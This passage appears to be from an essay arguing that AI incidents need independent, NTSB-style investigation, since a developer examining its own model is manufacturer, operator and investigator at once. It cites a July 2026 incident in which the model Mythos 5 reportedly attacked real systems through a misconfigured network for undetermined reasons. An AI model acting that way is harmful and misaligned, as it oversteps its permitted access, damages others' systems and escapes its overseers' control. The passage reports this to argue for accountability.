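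The NTSB published Egypt's objections as an attachment to its own report so that readers could compare the two. The manufacturer and the airline's representatives took part in the inquiry, but neither wrote its conclusions. A developer that investigates its own model is manufacturer, operator and investigator at once. In July 2026, an NTSB-style report on the package incident could have stated that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems through a misconfigured network, and that the reason for the model's actions was not determined.
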